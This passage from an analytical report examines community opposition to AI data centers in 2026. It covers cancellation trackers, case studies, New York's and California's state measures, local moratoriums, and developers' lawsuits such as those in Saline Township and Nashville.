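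But the totals also include projects that might never have gone ahead even without opposition. A company can announce a data center before it has a customer, financing or a supply of power. Peter Freed, a former director of energy strategy at Meta, told Heatmap that he expected developers to complete only about 10% of the projects then under way. If he is right, and the canceled projects were typical, only about $26 billion of Heatmap's $260 billion in canceled projects would have been built without opposition. Freed's figure is one person's estimate, though, and opponents may have stopped some projects that were more likely than most to be completed.

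Requests for electricity show a similar pattern. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that large users had asked the main Texas grid operator for more than 410 GW by April 2026, over 87% of it for data centers. The highest demand Texas has ever recorded is about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis classifies 311 GW of the requests as "phantom" data centers.

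Dollar values also cover different things across projects. For a canceled Amazon data center in Warrenton, Virginia, the only public figure is the $39 million price of the land. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the $8.85 billion figure is for a proposal that included one of the largest gas-fired power plants in the country.

Comparing the totals with the industry's annual spending can also mislead, because a developer spends the money for a large campus over several years. A canceled project therefore does not reduce one year's spending by its full announced value, and the developer may spend the money at another site. Fortune, for example, calculates that blocked and delayed projects equal 8% to 20% of what six large technology companies would spend in 2026, which the credit rating agency Moody's put at $785 billion. The range matches Data Center Watch's totals of $64 billion and $156 billion.

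### Whether opposition was the cause

The most detailed public study of why projects fail is *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), from Carbon Direct (now Relae). It covers 46 AI data centers in 20 states that developers canceled, withdrew or delayed between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. It includes a project only if community opposition was a primary or substantial cause, and leaves out those that failed for other reasons, such as trouble connecting to the grid. The 46 projects were worth $137 billion to $172 billion in total.

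Gutierrez sorts the outcomes into five groups:

| Outcome | Projects |
|---|---|
| Developer withdrew before a formal vote | 20 |
| Stalled by a moratorium, court order, election or unresolved rezoning | 14 |
| Formally denied | 7 |
| Withdrawn and revised | 3 |
| Zoning changed to prohibit data centers | 3 |

The study's groups add up to 47 projects, so it probably put one project in two groups. Governments formally refused or prohibited only ten projects, a little over a fifth. Another 14 had stalled and developers had revised three, so the study's summary goes too far when it attributes the "cancellation" of more than $170 billion to local opposition.

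The 20 withdrawals are the hardest to explain. A developer that gives up before a vote may have expected to lose, or it may have failed to find a customer or enough electricity. Only the company knows how much each problem mattered, and it has little reason to disclose this. Gutierrez's rule against counting grid problems helps only when those problems are on the public record.

The trackers also use one another's data. Gutierrez used Data Center Watch to find projects. The study's annual counts, six cancellations in 2024 and 25 in 2025, are the same as Heatmap Pro's, and the study cites Heatmap. With the more than 20 cancellations the study reports for early 2026, the total would be at least 51, more than the 46 projects in its own dataset. Matching numbers from two trackers may therefore come from a single count.

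Seven case studies give a better idea of how opposition works:

| Place | Announced value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Buckeye, Arizona | $14 billion | Developer withdrew after planners in two nearby cities objected |
| Monroe County, Georgia | About $6 billion | County board refused the rezoning 5–0 |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | About $1 billion | Google withdrew minutes before the deciding vote |
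| Peculiar, Missouri | $1.5 billion | Aldermen approved a rezoning, then removed data centers from the code |
| San Marcos, Texas | $1.5 billion | City council refused a service agreement 5–2 |
| Warrenton, Virginia | $39 million, land only | New council reversed the approval, and a court ruled the permit illegal |
| Pittsylvania County, Virginia | $8.85 billion, with a gas plant | County board refused the rezoning 6–1 |

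Opposition clearly stopped the project in Monroe County. Several hundred residents came to the meeting in August 2025, officials had to move it to a larger room, and the board voted unanimously. Residents had no formal opposition group and had organized through Facebook, yard signs, a newspaper column and meetings at a local restaurant.

Peculiar's aldermen blocked the project six months after approving a rezoning for it 6–0 in April 2024, a vote that Gutierrez reports but other accounts leave out. The rezoning had given the developer much of what it needed before residents changed the aldermen's minds. Most of the Festus council was unwilling to undo its own vote in this way.

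Google's withdrawal in Indiana was clearly a response to opposition as well, but it may not have been final. Residents learned only in July 2025 that Google was behind the company proposing the data center. Crowds then protested at public meetings, and Google withdrew just before the council voted in September. Withdrawing let Google apply again after three months, whereas a refusal would have barred a new application for a year. A tracker that records only the withdrawal would not show how soon Google could reapply.

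It is less clear that residents stopped the Buckeye project, which never reached a public hearing and drew almost no public testimony. Planners in Buckeye and Goodyear wrote letters saying the project did not fit their cities' plans, although neither city could veto a project on county land. A coalition of residents was also forming, and the developer withdrew all four applications in April 2024. Gutierrez calls the case a veto by professional staff.

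Pittsylvania County's board refused a project that combined a data center with a 3,500 MW gas plant. Three days before the vote, an environmental law group released a Harvard study estimating that pollution from the plant would cause $625 million in health costs, and residents cited the study repeatedly. It is impossible to know whether the board would have refused a data center that took its power from the grid.

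Gutierrez also looked at who lives within three miles of the 46 sites. Most of these communities were close to the national average in income and racial makeup. Only two had a high enough share of low-income residents to meet a federal threshold for environmental justice concerns, and only four met the threshold for people of color. Gutierrez concludes that the communities most at risk from pollution are almost absent from the record of successful opposition. This may be because they have less money and fewer lawyers. But Gutierrez did not compare the 46 sites with places where developers went ahead, so the study cannot show whether poorer communities fought and lost, chose not to fight, or received fewer proposals.

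### Delays with other causes

Data centers are also delayed for reasons other than local opposition. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate looked at 140 projects, totaling 16 GW, that developers planned to finish that year. It estimated that 30% to 50% of them would be late because of limited power supplies, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). It is unclear how much of the delay each one caused, so the estimate cannot be used to measure the effect of local opposition.

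Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) shows that the estimate is also worldwide. Up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction, even though a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. By spring, some news outlets reported that half of US data centers due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation.

Knuhtsen and colleagues strongly reject that version, arguing that Sightline's figures rely too heavily on announcements and miss much of the construction already under way. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast by only about 1% for data centers that the largest technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for space in North America that other companies build and lease out.

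SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors, so it has an interest in showing that rival estimates are wrong. Trackers that sell reports on local opposition call for the same caution, since their customers want to know about a growing risk. Still, the two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Knuhtsen and colleagues accept that opponents often defeat projects, but say that nearly all the defeated projects are early proposals with no equipment on order, no grid connection agreement and no chance of opening in 2026.

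SemiAnalysis's argument that local and state moratoriums have little effect is weaker. It argues that Maine's statewide pause would have affected almost nothing because less than 5 MW was in development there. But the pause would have applied only to data centers of at least 20 MW, so either the Jay project was much larger than 5 MW or it didn't need Governor Janet Mills's veto of the pause. SemiAnalysis may have left the project out because it was too speculative.

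Opposition can also slow a well-funded project. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect an Oracle campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, to open in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that delivery would begin in the first half of 2027. The developer first planned to run the campus on gas turbines and applied for two air permits, each just under the limit that would have brought stricter rules. State regulators received about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision by three months. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas.

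The data center campus was to get its gas through a new pipeline. In March 2026, the state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Different trackers could reasonably attribute the delay to local opposition, permits or the lack of a gas supply. Opponents added to the delay, but the campus could not have opened on time without the pipeline even if nobody had objected.

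### Construction continues to grow

National construction figures show no sign of a downturn. Vincent (2026), writing in *Reports* in August 2026, reviewed new research from Synergy Research, JLL and the Uptime Institute and found that construction and investment were still accelerating despite limits on power, a shortage of workers and community opposition. Industrial Info Resources, which sells data on industrial projects, reached the same conclusion that fall in *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*, while acknowledging that the cancellations and moratoriums are real.

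Industrial Info Resources counted US data centers due to start construction between January 2025 and December 2027, and found that developers had canceled about 132 and put 54 on hold, Egan reported in April. That is nearly four times as many projects as Data Center Watch counted for 2025, but together they were worth only $97.7 billion. They averaged about $525 million each, compared with $3.25 billion for Data Center Watch's projects. Industrial Info Resources did not limit its count to projects that met opposition, so many may have failed for ordinary commercial reasons.

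Shortages may also limit construction more than opposition does. According to Fortune, Moody's considered the supply of chips a more acute problem. Local votes do not always stop construction. In Saline, Michigan, work on a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it.

However, strong construction in 2026 does not prove that opposition has had little effect, because developers had secured the land and permits for most of those buildings before opposition became common. SemiAnalysis notes that more than four years can pass between buying land and opening a data center. A project that a council refused in 2026 might not have opened until 2028 or later, so construction figures would not yet reflect the refusal.

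Roughly half of the projects that met a backlash in 2026 were canceled, so PYMNTS was right that local resistance had become a major obstacle, if that means an obstacle to getting new sites approved. The evidence does not show that opposition reduced the total amount of construction. To test that, researchers would have to track whether refused projects moved to other sites and find out how many had land, power and a customer in the first place.

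## New York and California act while local limits continue, June to December 2026

If towns refuse data centers because their states have not acted, refusals should become less common once a state does act. Between June and September 2026, New York's governor paused some state permits for large data centers, and California's governor signed seven laws on their electricity, water and environmental effects.

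California cities kept adopting pauses in the weeks after the laws, which counts against the simplest version of the lag explanation. New York is a weaker test because its strictest measure, a bill the legislature passed in June, was still unsigned in early December, and because less is known about what its towns did after the governor's order.

### New York's June bill

The New York legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, in the last hours of its session. The vote was 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

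The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would stop the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing permits or other approvals to data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. The freeze would last one year from the day the law took effect. It would exempt data centers already under construction on that date, renewals or changes of existing permits, and research facilities controlled by a public institution.

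The bill counts all facilities under common ownership at one site as a single data center, so a developer could not avoid the freeze by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

Most of the bill would outlast the freeze. It would require:

- a public hearing in the host community at least three months before the state issues a permit, with 30 days' notice of the project's expected energy and water use and any public incentives
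- separate utility rates that charge large data centers the full cost of serving them, in place by June 2030
- renewable sources for a third of a data center's electricity from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040, if it uses 5 MW or more
- payments from large data centers for local benefits such as heat pumps, solar panels and drinking-water systems

State agencies would also have to study data centers' effects and recommend new rules. Their final report would be due within 18 months, but the freeze would end after 12, so the department could start issuing permits again before the recommendations were due.

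The freeze would bind a state agency but would not change local zoning powers. A town board could still rezone land for a data center during the freeze, or refuse one after it ended.

Some supporters of the bill wanted the state to take on work that towns were doing badly or not at all. Gay Nicholson of Sustainable Finger Lakes, a nonprofit fighting a large data center in the town of Lansing, said the burden of analyzing these projects "should not be put on volunteer planning board appointees". Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* also quotes Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group opposed to the bill, who said a statewide moratorium would signal that New York was "closed for business".

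Ed Nadeau, who leads a state association of pipe trades unions, objected only to the freeze. His members had trained for years to build data centers and wanted the jobs. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, answered that data centers create few jobs for the money they cost. The news outlet New York Focus had recently reported that a $77 million subsidy for one data center produced a single permanent job, a count that excludes the construction work Nadeau was worried about.

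### Governor Hochul's order

Shortly before the bill passed, Governor Kathy Hochul said that municipalities should decide about data centers. On July 14, less than six weeks after the vote, she signed Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state to pause large data centers statewide. According to King (2026), in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, she said the pause would give the state time to write rules to protect the environment and utility customers.

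Demand for power in New York had risen quickly. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that data centers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW to the state's grid by May 2026, and that more than 8 GW of those requests arrived in 2025. As in Texas, some of these projects may never be built, but New York still has to plan for them.

The order pauses discretionary environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 MW or more. The department can refuse these permits or attach conditions to them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), they may include permits for wetlands, air, water and stormwater. The pause covers expansions as well as new data centers, and it can apply to projects whose applications were pending or incomplete on July 14.

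Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the order has no fixed deadline. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, and news reports usually describe the pause as lasting one year.

| | June bill | Executive Order 62 |
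|---|---|---|
| Status on December 2, 2026 | Passed, not signed | In force since July 14 |
| Size covered | 20 MW or more | 50 MW or more |
| What it stops | All permits and approvals from the Department of Environmental Conservation | The department's discretionary environmental permits |
| End date | One year after it takes effect | When the state finishes its study |
| Main exemptions | Data centers already under construction, renewals of permits, public research facilities | Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education, among others |
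| Longer-term rules | Hearings, rates, renewable energy, local benefits, labor standards | Agencies study the effects and identify possible rules |

The order took effect immediately but left out data centers between 20 and 50 MW, which the bill would cover. About 200 people still gathered in the town of Lansing to urge Hochul to sign the bill, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026).

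New York's legislature can wait months before sending a bill to the governor. In *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, Dalban (2026) reports that Gonzalez spoke at a rally on December 2 while a bill with strict data center rules was on its way to Hochul. This was almost certainly the June bill. If Hochul signed it in December, its one-year freeze would run until December 2027, several months after she expected her own pause to end.

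### What New York towns did

The town of Oneonta, in central New York, adopted a 12-month moratorium on data centers in May 2026, before the state acted. Eco-Yotta, a technology company, wanted to rezone more than 150 acres of farmland there for a data center. William Rivera heard about the plan at a town meeting in 2025, later became town supervisor, and drafted the moratorium.

The measures the state later offered would address only some of Rivera's complaints. He said local governments struggle to get information about data centers, and the hearings and notices in the June bill would help with that. But he also wanted to protect what he called "pristine farmland", which neither new electricity rates nor a one-year state pause would do.

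It is harder to tell whether towns slowed down after July. *Can California Pass a Data Center Moratorium?* (JJ Lansing, 2026) lists Long Island among the areas that passed local limits in 2026, but those limits may have come before or after Hochul's order.

Towns still had reasons to set their own limits. The order did not cover smaller data centers and did not stop a town board from rezoning land. A developer could spend the year obtaining local approval and be ready when the state pause ended. A town that wanted its own rules on noise or farmland would need them in place by then.

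### California's seven laws

CalMatters reported that California's 2025 attempt to regulate data centers' energy use met resistance from technology companies, business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom, and ended in a law requiring regulators to write a report by 2027. Voters in Monterey Park banned data centers before legislators finished their 2026 bills. Legal Planet's *One Big Loser in the California Primary is Already Clear* (2026) calls the ban the first by voters in any California city.

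Legislators announced a compromise on two electricity bills on August 28, after negotiations that included Newsom. Both bills passed on August 31, the last day of the session. Newsom had vetoed earlier attempts to regulate the industry, so he was not certain to sign these. Golden State's *Regulate data centers?* (2026) predicted on September 2 that local opposition would continue even if he vetoed them.

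He signed seven bills on September 21. CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) called this a pivot from his past vetoes in the face of a growing backlash. Three began in the Senate (SB 886, SB 887 and SB 1168) and four in the Assembly (AB 1577, AB 2383, AB 2469 and AB 2619). Using a release from the governor's office, Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026) describes what they require as a package:

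| Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Data centers pay their share of grid upgrades, follow the state's rules on buying energy, and bring new clean power onto the grid |
| Water | Developers tell local governments and water suppliers about expected use, supply, efficiency and drought plans, and pay for any upgrades their projects need |
| Environmental review | Data centers cannot receive a blanket exemption from California's environmental review law |
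| Faster court review | Projects that want it must show that they will not shift costs to other customers and that they meet state standards for energy, water and fuel |

The package also includes requirements on workforce and land use.

SB 886 and AB 2383 require the California Public Utilities Commission to create special electricity rates for data centers, according to Pillsbury (2026), a law firm that advises developers and utilities. A company that used less power than it had promised, or left early, could owe minimum payments or exit fees. Developers would also have to disclose whether they had applied to connect the same data center elsewhere, which should help utilities identify duplicate requests.

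These rules address some of the main complaints about data centers, especially the fear that households will pay for the industry's power lines. They also give local officials information about water before those officials decide on a project. But the state chose, in Pillsbury's words, "managed growth rather than a statewide moratorium". A company that meets the requirements for how it builds and what it pays may still build wherever local zoning allows.

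The electricity rules will also take time, because the commission has to write them before they fully apply. Until then, utilities may sign interim agreements with data centers. A city council that met in October 2026 could not yet have seen whether the rules worked.

### California cities continue

Oakland's city council unanimously approved a 45-day moratorium on new data center approvals in the first half of October, a few weeks after Newsom signed the laws. CalMatters reported on October 22 that Oakland was the first city in Alameda County and the fourth in the San Francisco Bay Area to adopt such a measure. San Francisco approved a similar moratorium the same month.

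Other local governments were more hesitant. The Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors postponed a vote on permanently banning large data centers on unincorporated land after receiving an overwhelming amount of public comment. The city of Santa Clara considered a moratorium but moved ahead with new rules instead, including stricter limits on water and air pollution. Alhambra left the question to its voters in November.

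Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that tracks local measures nationwide, counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that California localities had passed or proposed since June. The group supports these measures and had worked with Gonzalez on New York's bill. Its count is weak evidence that localities kept acting after Newsom signed the laws, because it combines proposals with adopted measures and includes nearly four months before the signing. Oakland and San Francisco are better evidence because both acted afterward.

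Nicole Ghio, the group's California director, said that cities had been able to respond faster than the state to people who wanted to "press pause". Doug Kelly, who runs American Edge Project, a coalition that promotes data center construction, agreed that developers had often given communities too little say. His group offers an "AI Community Compact" with local guarantees on electricity costs, resources and early disclosure.

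Kelly argued that a community that bans data centers outright will lose all its "negotiating power". This argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause. A developer with no chance to build has little reason to offer concessions, but it may offer more if a city has paused applications and is still deciding its rules. The argument also doesn't apply to communities that would refuse a data center on any terms, since they have no need to negotiate.

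### Why the state laws did not end local pauses

The October 22 CalMatters headline says that cities acted "after state regulations don't scale up fast enough". Earlier events give the lag explanation some support. California's 2025 law produced only a report, and Monterey Park and Oneonta both acted before their states did. By September 2026, opponents had organized and councils had drafted measures, so state laws that might have reassured residents a year earlier may have come too late.

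However, delay alone does not explain why Oakland adopted a new pause after the state had acted. A council that had been waiting for state rules could have seen how they worked before adopting a pause. It might have paused applications until the utilities commission finished its rules, but then it would have been waiting for particular rules rather than responding to an inactive legislature.

The CalMatters article supports a different explanation, that the state offered disclosure, while residents wanted to stop construction. This fits the timing in California better. It slightly understates what the laws do, since they also make data centers pay for grid and water upgrades, but only a local vote or a state moratorium could let residents keep a data center out of their neighborhood.

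Opponents elsewhere in California drew the same distinction. Advocates pointed to New York's pause as a model for their state. JJ Lansing reported in December that organizers hoped the legislature would consider a statewide moratorium.

New York complicates this explanation. Hochul temporarily stopped permits for the largest data centers, but people in the town of Lansing still wanted the broader bill. They may have wanted it because her order covered fewer data centers, or because they wanted permanent rules.

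Alternatively, local opposition may not depend on what the state does. Oneonta's dispute began with a plan to rezone farmland and would probably have happened under almost any state electricity policy.

State action can affect where opponents direct their efforts and what they ask for, even if it does not start or end a local fight. Nicholson asked for state help because volunteer planners could not keep up, and Warren, Maine, proposed a local moratorium after Governor Mills vetoed the statewide one.

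Local opposition may also have influenced state policy, since it came before the main state measures in both New York and California. Newsom signed the seven laws during a public backlash, and Hochul first left the decision to municipalities, then paused permits herself. If opposition helped produce these measures, states with strong laws may also be states where opposition was already strong. A simple comparison of states could then make regulation appear to increase local refusals.

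The dates best support the view that residents wanted the power to stop or postpone a project, and the laws did not give it to them. The lag may explain why some residents first turned to their councils, but it does not explain why councils kept passing limits after the state acted.

### What two states cannot prove

Local measures were increasing across the country at the same time. The US Data Center Moratorium Tracker had recorded 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 by December 2, 2026, according to JJ Lansing. California's new pauses may have been part of this national increase, and California might have had more of them without the seven laws.

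The period after the laws was also short. Oakland acted within about three weeks, when few residents could have noticed any change. If the new electricity rates keep household bills down, some opposition may fade in 2027 or later, though concern about bills would probably fade sooner than objections to a building's noise or location.

A better test would compare similar localities in states with and without new rules, counting only measures adopted in the months before and after each law took effect. It would also have to account for the number of proposed data centers, because a town where no one has proposed building one has less reason to adopt a ban or pause.

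New York and California are also unusual because they regulated data centers while leaving local control in place. Other states have reduced local refusals by limiting the power to refuse. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* describes states that require local officials to process permits faster or that limit the grounds for rejecting them, as well as West Virginia's broader law. New York and California can therefore show only that local refusals may continue after this kind of state regulation.

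Local officials also sometimes approve very large projects despite protests. In spring 2026, the Box Elder County commission in Utah voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data center, more than twice the size of Manhattan. Evidence from Oakland and San Francisco may not predict decisions in a rural county whose officials want the investment.

### Whether pauses can replace oversight

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argued in July that local moratoriums are no substitute for oversight. A pause may calm residents for a while, Brookings said, but it does not slow projects already under way or reduce the demand for computing. Once the pause ends, residents may know no more about a data center's water use than before.

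Brookings wanted states to protect electricity customers with binding rules rather than rely on companies' voluntary pledges. It also recommended reporting or audits, town halls, and community benefit agreements. It was more critical of long-term bans, warning that broadly written ones could harm the digital economy.

Supporters of pauses reply that governments need time to write such rules. Bridge Rauch, an organizer with the Clean Air Coalition of Western New York, called large data centers a "new and unregulated industrial sector" and said that communities and the state needed time to pass regulations. Liz Moran of the environmental law group Earthjustice made a similar case for New York's bill in the group's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*, saying the state should conduct a thoughtful review before it experienced the "buyers' remorse" of other states.

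The two sides disagree less about pauses than the title of the Brookings essay suggests. Brookings accepts a pause if officials use it to gather information and involve residents, and AI Now and Local Progress also expect officials to write rules during a pause. There is more disagreement about permanent bans, because Brookings wants to manage construction while some residents want no data centers built.

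A pause also has to last long enough for the work it is meant to allow. Hochul's order keeps the pause in place until the study is complete, but a slow study could leave developers waiting much longer than a year. New York's June bill gives developers a fixed end date, though permits could resume before the state finishes its report.

Oakland's 45-day moratorium is far shorter than the 180 days AI Now recommends. Unless the council extended it, it would have expired by the end of November, probably too soon for staff to write and adopt detailed standards. Santa Clara chose to work on its rules without a pause, which avoids a deadline but may allow developers to apply under the old rules until the new ones take effect.

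## How developers, courts, states and Washington have responded

Developers' lawsuits have ended some local refusals and pauses. A refusal is most likely to hold if state law clearly gives the local government the power it used, officials followed the required procedure, and the developer had not yet gained a right to build under the old rules. In some states, it also helps if the zoning code allows industry somewhere in the community.

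Developers usually make one or more of five legal claims:

| Claim | What the developer argues |
|---|---|
| Exclusionary zoning | The community unreasonably leaves no place for a legitimate use of land |
| Vested rights | The developer applied for or obtained a permit before the rules changed, so the old rules apply |
| Defective procedure | Officials skipped a notice, hearing, vote or finding that the law requires |
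| Lack of authority | State law never gave the local government the power it used |
| Taking | The rule costs the owner so much that the government must pay compensation |

In August 2026, TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported that developers had begun suing over local opposition and were already winning. By early December, lawsuits had ended pauses in Imperial County, California, and Hill County, Texas, but developers had lost in Hood County, Texas, and in Nashville. Their biggest success was in Saline Township, Michigan, though no judge ruled on whether the township's refusal was lawful.

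### Saline Township

The developer Related Digital wanted to build a data center for Oracle and OpenAI on farmland in Saline Township, a community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor. On September 10, 2025, the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the 575-acre property. Treasurer Jennifer Zink said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the township's emergency services were not prepared, according to Planet Detroit (2025).

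A company affiliated with Related Digital sued two days later. The Saline Post's *Related Digital, Landowners Sue Saline Township for Rezoning Denial* lists members of two landowning families, the Feldkamps and the Wilkins, among the other plaintiffs. They accused the township of exclusionary zoning. The claim was a serious threat because the township had no industrial areas, so the plaintiffs could argue that its zoning left no place for a data center.

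Lawyers also warned the board that the plaintiffs could add a demand for large damages. Tim Bruneau, a resident, said the township's lawyers had scared the board by mentioning a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community in a zoning dispute. Fred Lucas, the township's attorney, had called such an outcome "rare" but "not impossible".

On October 1 the board met with its lawyers and the planning commission in closed session for more than two hours, then voted 4–1 for a settlement. The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* reports that only Supervisor Jim Marion voted no. At least three of the five members therefore voted to allow the data center three weeks after voting to refuse it. Judge Julia Owdziej signed the resulting consent judgment, a court order recording the terms the parties agreed on (Sheldon, *Saline Township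 Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*).

Under the settlement, Related Digital agreed to:

- pay $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for community projects
- avoid using water for cooling and keep noise to 55 decibels
- preserve about 200 acres of the site and not expand the data center
- set up a fund to pay for decommissioning it

Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" and said the township would have lost these protections if the court had ruled against it. He also thought having one industrial site would protect the township from further claims of exclusionary zoning. Bruneau thought the board should have asked for much more money or refused to settle.

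Residents then tried to reopen the case. Kathryn Haushalter asked to join the lawsuit to challenge the judgment, arguing that the township's ordinance prohibited this kind of conditional rezoning and that the board had not properly voted in public. Meeting minutes seemed to support her on the vote, but the township said the minutes were wrong and produced a transcript showing that the board had voted in open session. Owdziej denied the request, Sheldon reported in *Judge Owdzie Denies Civil Suit Brought By Township Resident Kathryn Haushalter*. Haushalter's lawyer objected that the judge had treated a 60-day delay as too long.

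The settlement also made it harder for residents to force a public vote. In January 2026 the board updated the zoning map to show the data center, and residents complained that this blocked a referendum. Related Digital replied that the board had only recorded what the judgment already allowed, ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported.

Construction started in February 2026, according to The American Bazaar. This was after the settlement and about five months after the township board voted against the data center. Fortune's account is misleading because it says that residents cast the vote and that work began weeks later. Investors agreed in April to finance the $16 billion project.

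Other cost estimates range from $7 billion, in an early Planet Detroit report, to $56 billion, in a June 2026 Bridge Michigan story. The higher figures may include the computers as well as the buildings. By mid-August the township board had also approved a property tax abatement for the project. One resident asked the state tax commission to intervene, and her attorney argued that the township had skipped crucial steps (Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues* (2026)).

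Saline Township is therefore a poor guide to how a court would rule on a similar refusal. It shows how the risk of a large judgment can lead a small township to settle. Lucas said that other communities might have more room to push back, because Saline's lack of industrial land had put it in an unusually weak position.

### Lawsuits over moratoriums

The clearest 2026 judgment on a data center moratorium came from Imperial County, California. The county's supervisors adopted a 45-day pause in June and unanimously extended it to one year in July. inewsource (2026) reported that staff could still process applications but could not approve them. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, a developer with applications before the county, sued.

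On August 21, Judge Jeffrey Jones ruled that Imperial County had to set its moratorium aside. California lets a county adopt an urgent pause only if it finds that approving permits would endanger the public's health, safety or welfare, and that this threat is "current and immediate". According to Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026), the county's first ordinance said only that new permits "may result" in data centers that conflicted with rules the county was considering. The July ordinance was stronger because it said permits were imminent and would cause such a conflict, but it still referred to "concerns" and "potential harms" without naming any.

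Jones wrote that if the county had stated facts showing how approvals would threaten the public, he would not have reweighed them or decided whether they were true. The county therefore lost because of how it justified the pause, and it may be able to fix that justification. It announced on August 31 that it was preparing a new moratorium (Imperial County (2026)). Jones did not decide whether a properly written pause could stop applications that were already complete, or whether the county had unfairly singled out one project.

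The county had lost its pause, but the developer still could not build because a judge, in another ruling, had required a full environmental impact report for the data center complex. The judge rejected the county's treatment of the permits as ministerial, a term for approvals that involve no judgment by officials (Dodd (2026), in *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review*).

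A trial court's decision does not bind judges elsewhere in California, but cities that adopt urgent pauses under the same law have to make the same findings. A council that lists specific harms, such as a water shortage during a drought, should be safer in court than one that mentions only residents' concerns.

In Texas, where counties generally cannot zone land, the main problem was whether a county had the authority to pause data centers. Hill County's commissioners voted 3–2 in early May to pause them in unincorporated areas for a year. RCM Hill, which said it had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for a data center, sued on May 27, arguing that the county had "exceeded its lawful powers". The county repealed the pause in early June, before any court ruled on it, and adopted new approval procedures, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on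 Data Center* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) found that almost half of the state's planned data centers are in unincorporated areas, compared with 12% of existing ones, so more projects will fall outside city zoning.

Hood County, Texas, had declined to adopt a moratorium because of similar doubts, and it did better in court. The developers of two proposed data centers sued, claiming that the county had automatically approved the concept plan both projects depended on. In July a judge dismissed the lawsuit, leaving the county free to review the proposals (KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026)). Texas counties can still use their review powers even if they cannot ban data centers.

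A pause can also fail without a lawsuit. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month moratorium invalid soon after the county board approved it. The county could then consider Hut 8's proposed $5 billion data center as early as August, according to Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*. More cases are likely. In Michigan, the same state as Saline Township, a developer has sued the city of Gibraltar over its one-year moratorium, according to CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*.

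### When a developer gains a right to build

Nashville's dispute over a data center beside its zoo depends on when a developer gains the legal right to build under the existing rules. On July 21, 2026, the Metro Council unanimously paused data center permits until December 1 and passed permanent rules at the same meeting, according to Nashville Scene. The rules prohibit large data centers within half a mile of a zoo. But the developer, DC BLOX, had already applied for permits, and WPLN warned that a recently amended state law might protect its project.

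The city's zoning administrator, Joel Hargis, agreed with the company. He had classified the proposed data center first as an office and later as a warehouse, both of which the old zoning allowed. In a November letter, he wrote that Tennessee law required the city to review an application under the rules in force when the developer filed it. Council member Courtney Johnston answered that a developer could then "draw a snowman on a piece of paper", call it a site plan and claim vested rights (Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026)).

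On December 3 the city's Board of Zoning Appeals unanimously sided with Johnston and the zoo. DC BLOX's lawyer had argued that "you vest at the time of the application", while the zoo's lawyer said building permits vest only when the city issues them. Focal News' *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026) reports that the new rules now apply to the site and that the company is considering its next steps.

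If a court accepts the company's position, councils in Tennessee will have to change their rules before a developer files, but if it accepts the zoo's, they may have until staff issue a permit. The pause mattered less than either date because the council adopted permanent rules the same night.

DC BLOX had also sued in federal court in August, claiming the moratorium violated its right to equal protection because the council had hastily adopted it in response to one project (Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026)). A judge dismissed the case in October, partly because the company was inconsistent about what property interest it was claiming (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). The judge dismissed it without prejudice, so the company may refile, and another hearing was due on December 1.

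Nashville's mayor proposed stopping the data center by taking the property through eminent domain, a more expensive approach because the city would have to pay for the site. DC BLOX bought it in July for $23 million.

### Whether a pause is a taking

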